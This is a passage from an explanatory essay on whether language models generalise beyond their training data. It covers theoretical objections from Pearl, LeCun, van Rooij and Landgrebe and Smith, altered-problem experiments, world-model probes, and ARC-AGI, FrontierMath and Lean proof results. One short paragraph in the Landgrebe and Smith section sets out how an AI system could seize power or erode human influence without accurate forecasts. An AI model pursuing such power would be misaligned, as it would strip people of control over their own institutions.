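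The researchers then let the learner act in worlds where D was the main influence on E. It found the link by experiment and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen anyone test. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, could also apply such strategies to new cases when its prompt contained worked examples with explanations.

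These results are consistent with the theorem, since the learner needed more than passive observation. Its training records contained interventions, and it had to carry out its own at test time. The worlds were also tiny, and the learner had a near-perfect expert to copy and unlimited fresh examples, neither of which a laboratory offers. But the experiments undercut the inference that a system trained by passive prediction cannot reason about causes.

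Pearl's criticism therefore holds for a system that only observes, but applies much less clearly to an agent. He expects that machines will one day propose causal models and test them against evidence, and he never applied the criticism to machines in general. In the Quanta interview, he described the next step as a robot scientist that plans an experiment and answers an open scientific question. If agents built on language models did this regularly, on questions whose answers were not already in their training text, his criticism would no longer hold for them.

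### LeCun and compounding errors

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more specific complaint about how language models write. A model that produces one token after another, each based on those before it, is called autoregressive. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

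P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1 percent, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun called such models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. The trade publication PPC Land reported that he repeated this view at New York University in September 2025.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected later. LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether either assumption holds for trained systems that use a checker to guide their output. For instance, a programming agent can test its code and fix the errors it finds.

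Suppose that such checks catch and correct nine errors in ten. The effective error rate drops to 0.1 percent, and the chance that a 100-token answer is correct rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. At 1,000 tokens the chance is 37 percent again, so catching a fixed share of errors delays the decline but does not prevent it.

The decline stops if the system can return to the right path at any later point. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10 percent chance at each token of getting back. The probability of being on the right path then settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91 percent, however long the answer becomes. These numbers are invented. The real ones depend on the task, since a programmer can undo a faulty edit but a company may never recover a payment to the wrong account.

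METR's measurements suggest that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant error rate predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 289 minutes. If its chance of failing had been the same in every minute of a task, it would have succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes and 0.3 percent of the time on forty-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve instead gives 80 percent success on 27-minute tasks and 22 percent on forty-hour tasks. The model may be recovering from errors, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also flatten the curve.

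Even if the formula were exact, halving a small e would double the length of answer that a model can complete at a given success rate, so the formula sets no fixed limit on that length. If developers keep halving e, they get the repeated doublings that METR has measured.

LeCun has other arguments that don't depend on the formula. He thinks language models know too little about how the world works, because most human and animal knowledge is not in words. He estimates that a large model's training text came to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, and a ten-year-old learns to clear a dinner table at the first attempt. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, similarly defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.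 LeCun also objects that a language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question.

LeCun proposes to build systems around a world model, a component that predicts the results of possible actions. The system searches for the sequence of actions that best meets its goal within built-in safety limits. It plans at several levels. To get from an office in New York to Paris, it first decides to go to the airport, then to take a taxi there, then to walk down to the street. It learns to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail, because predicting the movement of each leaf in a video, for example, would be hopeless and useless. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he adds that scientists could run such a model backwards, from a desired property of a chemical compound to the interventions that would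 produce it. He calls this a causal world model, and it would answer questions at Pearl's second level.

Later systems have weakened some of the wider case. The 2024 lecture listed mathematics, planning and the use of tools such as calculators as weaknesses of language models. Agents now routinely use tools, and reasoning models get around the fixed computation per token by writing out intermediate steps. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown told LeCun that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Brown also cited studies of models' inner workings as a sign that they form their own pathways for mathematics. The comparison in bytes is also weak, because what the eye sees hardly changes from moment to moment, and children born blind still learn to reason.

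LeCun's argument is stronger when it concerns the physical world. He told Brown that language models are useful and hold superhuman amounts of knowledge in text form, but lack a basic understanding of physical reality. METR's reported two-minute horizon for making coffee fits that view.

LeCun's argument applies only to models that generate token by token. His alternative also learns from data, so the argument doesn't cover machine learning as a whole, let alone all machines. He told his Harvard audience that machines will without question eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, so he disputes only when and how that will happen. If a company got world models to work next year, his argument would be no reason to feel reassured about the years after. It would count against him if agents' success barely fell as tasks got longer, or if a robot controlled by a language model learned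 to clear a table as fast as the ten-year-old in his example.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large instances. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable. They say any AI built in the short run is "at best" a decoy.

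Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves suitably in situations drawn from D. The standard is low:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that suit s, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the size n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, and her method may even fail on most attempts.

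The proof connects her task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that is already known to be intractable. Somebody supplies examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could feed it these examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would show that the labels were predictable. The method would therefore provide an efficient solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since no such solution is thought to exist, the learning method is not thought to exist either.

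Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the story, but in the proof it means any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those distributions use a cryptographic function to scramble the answers so thoroughly that no method could learn them. Human behaviour is much more orderly; a chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. The proof shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but leaves open whether some method can learn what people do.

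To illustrate this, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the task of telling bright images from dark ones. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would make that task intractable too, although a few lines of code can do it. A report on the Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij includes an important condition, that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning method makes such assumptions. For instance, the networks that first did well at recognising photographs had a layout suited to the structure of natural images.

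To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour precisely enough for mathematics, which nobody has done. One could argue instead that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that the data could then include the written steps, which would make learning easier, and that people may in practice use only algorithms close to known ones. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable, and he thinks nobody has proved it either way.

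If the proof worked, it would cover every method that learns from examples of human behaviour, including the first stage of training for all of today's language models. It wouldn't cover programs that people write by hand, and it wouldn't obviously cover reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model doesn't have to copy anyone. It would matter less for domination than for cognitive science, because a system can defeat people without resembling them, as chess programs do.

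Language models are already evidence against the broad claim. They predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, so at least this part of human behaviour is learnable at the text lengths in use. Defenders of the claim would have to identify another important part of human behaviour and show that no learner can predict it better than chance as situations become more complex.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

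Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), make the most sweeping claim, that AGI is impossible on any computer for mathematical reasons. A second edition keeps the core argument, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
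2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software.
3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough for that.
4. So nobody can build such a machine, or a more intelligent one.

They call a system complex, roughly, if its behaviour depends on a long history and loses essential features when researchers average over it. Approximations soon fail because their errors grow exponentially. Human societies are complex in this sense too, so an AI system would also have to act in a world that it can't model. They say conversation has no stable distribution from which to collect adequate training examples. Smith said in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules but cannot discover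 the rules of just any activity in an open environment.

Reviewers disagree about the book. Saba's (2022) review, also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, rejects the second and third steps.

On the third, Rapaport accuses Landgrebe and Smith of passing from "we don't know how" to "it can't be done". They compare their result to Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. Turing's proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction. They argue that existing mathematics can't model complex systems, and rely on physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg for the claim that no mathematical revolution will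 change this. Rapaport adds that a textbook on complex systems they cite says the opposite, that such systems can be understood.

On the second step, he distinguishes reproducing how a brain works from producing comparable results in some other way. Most AI researchers want the results. People's brains also differ, so there is no single brain to copy, and a machine only has to come within the human range.

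Rapaport's more general objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. No human driver is that reliable, and a sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Rapaport also argues that people have to rely on partial models of a complex world, because someone who tried to take in everything would be unable to act. If people can manage with partial models, we need a further argument to show that machines never could.

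The book holds that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that it is impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months of the book's publication. Rapaport suggests that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it. In the book's defense, chatbots still make errors that no attentive person would, but its claim that data collection could not even begin was too strong.

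An agent would refute the practical form of the argument if it ran a business or drove in ordinary traffic for months, through changing conditions, about as reliably as a competent person. Objecting that its model of the world was still inexact would hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

The title also claims more than the argument could establish. Ruling a society doesn't require an accurate model of it. Governments run economies they can't forecast, and stay in power because they are stronger than their rivals or because people obey them. An AI system with equally poor forecasts could seize power if it was quicker or better coordinated than its opponents. People might also gradually lose influence to AI systems that lack general intelligence.

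## Experiments that alter familiar problems or look inside the model

Theory has not settled whether systems trained on text learn general procedures, so researchers test the systems directly. Some change the superficial details of a problem but keep its logic. A model should solve the new version if it worked out the original answer, but not if it only remembered it. Others look inside a network for a representation of what produced its training data, such as the positions of the pieces in a game it saw only as lists of moves.

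A single change to a problem is often not enough to tell whether a model is remembering or reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes models that sometimes gave the right answer to a school mathematics problem before writing out any reasoning. They might have calculated the answer internally or seen it in training. A small edit that changes the problem's meaning helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer. A paraphrase also helps, because it should not affect the answer of a model that reasons.

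Most of the dispute is about the wide middle ground between memorisation and reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact recall of text seen before, which usually fails when the wording changes more than slightly. A model can do much better than that by recognising a type of problem and applying the usual steps, but it can still go wrong when those steps don't fit.

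### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave them 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant clause. These are some of the scores, in percent:

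| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

All of these models are now obsolete, but people often cite the paper as proof that language models only match patterns. Its four tests vary widely in how strongly they support that conclusion.

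Changing the names and numbers in the questions only slightly lowered the best models' scores. Most of the 25 models scored somewhat higher on the original questions than on the new versions, which could mean that the originals had leaked into their training data. But a score on 100 questions is imprecise. o1-preview's score of 96 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop of 3.3 points could be due to chance. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses a recent paper to show how such comparisons go wrong, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in their appendix that their drops are not statistically significant under the post's assumptions.

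They also note that scores varied across the 50 versions, which they would not expect from a pupil who understood the mathematics. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If the model had solved every version of some templates and no version of the others, all 50 scores would have been identical and the standard deviation would have been zero. If it had had a 79 percent chance of solving each question, the standard deviation would have been about 4.1. The actual figure is between these, so the model solved some templates dependably and others only with some names and numbers, which made it unreliable but still able to do far more than repeat answers to the original questions.

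One test added conditions to simple questions. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after 10 minutes. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. The small models' scores roughly halved, but o1-preview's did not fall, so by 2024 the strongest model no longer had this weakness.

Adding the irrelevant clause lowered scores the most. In one question Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Another question gives today's prices and includes the fact that they were 10 percent lower last year, and o1-preview took 10 percent off. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra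 clause did not restore most of their scores.

This looks like a learned habit, since textbook problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers. Pupils learn the same habit, and some would presumably make the same mistake on the kiwi problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues rely on what one would expect of a pupil rather than on pupils' scores, so we can't tell from their results whether a class of twelve-year-olds would do better than o1-preview's 77 percent.

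*MemoReason* (September 2026), a related test, found a much milder effect. It replaced the real people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models to reason about the result. When the replacements changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse. On questions about dates and times, for instance, five models had significant drops of 4.4 to 15.6 percent. When the correct answer stayed the same, only three of the nine did significantly worse, and results ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.5. Familiar facts evidently help models, or interfere when the document contradicts them. But a model that could only recall answers should have failed nearly every question whose answer had changed.

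### Puzzles that grow one step at a time

Four of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic and two colleagues later tested reasoning models. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), includes one of the few comparisons with people. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the newer exam was no harder. The models scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, perhaps because the 2024 questions had been online long enough to enter their training data.

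The researchers avoided this problem by using four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place it on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and ran each model 25 times on every puzzle at each size.

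On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, these models wrote less reasoning, though they were well within their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

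The most telling result comes from River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents must share a small boat without any actor being left with a rival agent. The three-pair version takes 11 moves to solve, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made a mistake after about four, although it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had probably seen few solutions because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

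Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. He made three main points:

- The models had limited room to answer. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens hold the solution for 12 or 13 disks at most. Some models broke off earlier, remarking that they wanted to keep the answer short.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had counted these cases as failures.
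- When he asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all their programs worked. He ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The unsolvable cases were a mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version, along with all towers of more than 12 disks. The collapse remained because it starts at smaller sizes. Limits on answer length can't explain it either, because with eight disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model would run out of space.

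The models' success at writing programs that solve the puzzles is harder to dismiss. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably occur in the training data. They compare the test to a calculus exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student can integrate by hand. That reply is fair if the question is how language models reason, but it matters less for what AI systems could do in the world, since agents can write and run code.

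### Slips and missing procedures

A model that has the right procedure can still fail suddenly as disks are added. If it makes the right move 99 percent of the time, it solves five disks in 73 percent of attempts, seven in 28 percent, eight in 8 percent and nine in 0.6 percent. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move makes the success rate drop steeply over a few disks. This calculation uses LeCun's formula for compounding errors, applied to moves instead of tokens.

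*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks were labelled in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless. As the number of requested moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if random errors accumulate. Accuracy followed a similar curve on a problem about lists of numbers, even though the prompt described the algorithm in detail.

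Apple's data only partly fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, and a constant error rate per move would not produce that difference. The explanation also doesn't account for four correct moves in one puzzle and a hundred in another, unless the error rate depends heavily on how familiar the puzzle is.

Random slips have a remedy that missing procedures lack, which is to ask again. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A program asked a language model for one move at a time and kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the wrong answer wins with probability

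P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p at 99 percent and k at 4, the chance of an error is about one in 96 million for each move and about 1 percent for the whole solution. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

Majority voting over repeated attempts would not help a model that usually subtracts the small kiwis, because most of the votes would go to the same wrong answer. Repeated attempts can therefore distinguish the two kinds of failure. If the wrong answers to an altered problem are scattered and the right answer is the most common, the model has a usable procedure but applies it unreliably. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, its procedure is wrong for that problem.

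One failure on an altered problem proves little, since people also make slips. To show that a model does not generalise, an experiment would need to find that the model scores near chance on the altered versions, that repeated attempts don't help, and that people do well under the same conditions. Phi-3-mini's score of 18 percent on questions with an irrelevant clause and Claude's failure on an 11-move River Crossing are some evidence that those models do not generalise. For o1-preview and the models in *MemoReason*, the evidence supports only the claim that they fail more often on unfamiliar versions.

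Unreliability can still be a serious obstacle. People designed the million-step system and divided the task into moves before the model began, but nobody has divided the work of an office or a government department this way.

### A board inside an Othello player

Other experiments look inside the model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares. They wanted to see whether learning to predict moves could give the model an internal picture of the game. The transcripts listed only the squares played, without describing the board, the colours or the rules, and the model's only task was to continue a game with a legal move.

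The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that predict from the model's internal activity whether each square is black, white or empty. The probes could recover the board. But a probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers changed the internal activity to match a different board. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, so its internal board was one of the causes of its output.

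At first only complicated probes worked well, which left open how much of the board the probes themselves had constructed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a very simple probe is enough if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty, because the model's code for a tile depends on whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model and a method meant to avoid the weaknesses of probes, and reported more direct evidence for an internal board.

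Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a more demanding test, which was whether a model relies on the board position when it learns something new. They gave Othello models small sets of new examples whose answers depended only on the position, then examined how the models generalized to other positions. The models often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A model trained to reconstruct the board often misplaced tiles, but its reconstruction frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the real board.

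The internal board still helped when the researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more tiles. A network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time, against 75 percent for an identical network without that training. Learning to predict moves had therefore produced a representation of the hidden board, but mainly of the parts that matter for legal moves. The network will make mistakes on a new task that needs the other parts.

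### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. The sun attracts a planet with force

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft, about which an ellipse fitted to a planet's path has nothing to tell.

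There are accordingly two ways to predict where a planet will be next. Kepler's way is to fit an ellipse to all the known positions and continue along it. Newton's way is to take the last two positions, which give the speed and direction, calculate the pull of the sun, and move the planet one small step:

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) − GM x(t) Δt² / r³

Here x is the planet's position measured from the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is the length of the step. The two methods give the same predictions for an undisturbed planet, so an observer who saw only those predictions could not tell which method a system was using.

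The two methods make different predictions once something disturbs the planet. Suppose the planet circles the sun once a year at the Earth's distance, and a rocket suddenly makes it 10 percent faster. Newton's method predicts a longer orbit that lasts 1.42 years and reaches 1.53 times the Earth's distance from the sun. A system that fits one ellipse to all past positions will at first keep predicting the old circle, because nearly all of those positions lie on it. If the training data contain no rockets, the training score does not penalise this mistake.

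Vafa and colleagues trained a network of 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. For systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which, unlike gravity, doesn't depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula.

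A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no method could work out the force on it from positions alone. To make the test fairer, the researchers also supplied the true force at two moments from each solar system in the test, so that only distance varied. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search program found Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network at first treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than any other two, and training only partly corrected this. The network therefore represented distance poorly, which made it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

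When the researchers used ordinary numbers as input and added some noise in training to stabilize the predictions, the network learned a coherent method, but it was Kepler's. When it was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. When it was given only two positions, the pattern reversed, and it encoded the force almost perfectly. The researchers had chosen two because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

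The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because it used 100 positions rather than two and so averaged out more of the noise. Training that rewards only accuracy would therefore favour the method without the force. This illustrates Pearl's gap between association and intervention. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with truly new situations.

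Both experiments used small networks trained only on orbits, while a frontier model has also been trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, with ten force values for each, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. This was a small trial of models that are now more than a year old, and it tested whether they would recognise an unnamed quantity, which is harder than applying a named law. Still, it shows that a model can fail to apply a law that was in its training text. People do this too, and astronomers worked with Kepler's ellipses for decades before anyone explained them.

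### Recall and reasoning inside language models

Studies of the internal activity of general language models suggest that the models use both recall and reasoning. A network's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a weighted sum of them. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction governs the balance between reasoning and memory. Other researchers have since used such a direction to guide reinforcement learning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* accepts that one direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for a remembered fact. This is evidence against the idea that a model treats every question as a search for stored text. It is weaker evidence about how the reasoning works, because the direction might partly reflect the type of question asked.

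Closer studies find that models use a mixture of methods. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which networks handled Othello and arithmetic with what the researchers called a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that together usually give the right answer. They also cite work in which language models pieced together a fact from scattered hints in their training data and then used it in new tasks. However, *Beyond Fixed Directions* notes that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to infer that B is A.

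A large enough collection of narrow rules can be hard to distinguish from a general procedure until a case comes up that no rule covers. Probes offer limited help in finding such cases, because researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. They could search for an Othello board or an ellipse because they already knew the game and the physics. Nobody has a comparable description of what a model would need to represent to run a company or plan a military campaign.

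## Results on problems the systems had not seen

A new problem tests the curve-fitting objection more directly than an altered version of a familiar one, because a model that has only stored its training text has no answer to retrieve. But it can be hard to establish that a problem is new. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had only found overlooked solution attempts on the internet and reproduced them. Days later the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. The proof was correct, but it solved the easier of two versions of the problem. Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers, and without that condition the answer followed from a known theorem.

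### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it learns new ones. Developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough training examples or building in enough knowledge. A chess program can beat every living person and still be unable to play draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the tasks were from that practice. If two pupils get the same mark, one after ten worked examples and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

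His ARC-AGI tests try to measure this. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape and paint it red. The test-taker must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell correct. The rules rely on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each task has a different rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

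The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3 percent in 2025 to 95 percent in 2026, though the second figure is OpenAI's own. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games that have no instructions. The player must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

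The two setups used different harnesses, the programs that turn a model into an agent and control how much of the past stays in its input. This matters a lot in a long game, where a player who forgets what a button did has to find out again. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so the foundation uses the 62.7 percent score from that harness for comparisons. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's input.

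The 37-point gap therefore reflects the surrounding software, since the model and the day were the same. Anyone who compared March's 0.5 percent with 99.9 percent would credit the model with some of the work of OpenAI's engineers. But companies also use harnesses when they deploy a model, so the higher score may better indicate what a finished product can do.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Success on one test can't show that no such tasks remain.

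The history of these tests offers some support to both sides. Models that were already good at many other tasks started near zero on ARC-AGI-2 and again on ARC-AGI-3, so their skills did not carry over to the new format. Within about a year, scores on each had risen enormously. Sceptics suspect targeted training, since a developer can write thousands of similar puzzles or games and train a model on them. By Chollet's definition, a high score that required so much practice would be weak evidence of intelligence. Scores from the day a new kind of test comes out are the most informative, because nobody has had a chance to prepare for it, and so far those scores have supported the sceptics.

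### From exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Tier 4, the hardest part, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of a corrected set of 43, or 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It later solved the only problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has had access to many of its problems, so its models' scores are weaker evidence than a rival's would be that AI systems can solve problems they have not seen.

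FrontierMath problems also have known answers. Astra did much worse on open problems. In a run with a fixed budget, it solved 2 of 68 problems from Erdős's list, or 3 percent. Many of these problems had gone unsolved for decades, though, and few professional mathematicians could solve even two of them on request.

One of OpenAI's models had already solved a harder problem in May 2026, when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so the model's reliance on its training text doesn't mean it merely recalled the result.

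### How a computer checks a proof

The AI-written proofs of 2026 are often too long or too strange for people to judge, so mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof spells out every definition and inference. A small program called the kernel then uses fixed rules, rather than learned statistics, to check that each inference follows from the axioms and results already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

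Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem that people care about. A reader of *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) remarks that formal verification doesn't answer the question "did I write down the right thing?" People still have to check the statement, which may be one line long even when the proof runs to millions of lines.

AI systems can now write such proofs themselves. In August 2026 Claude took eleven days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says its staff occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but Claude's proof shows that agents can keep a very long argument free of errors if a checker reports each mistake.

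### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Navier-Stokes problem

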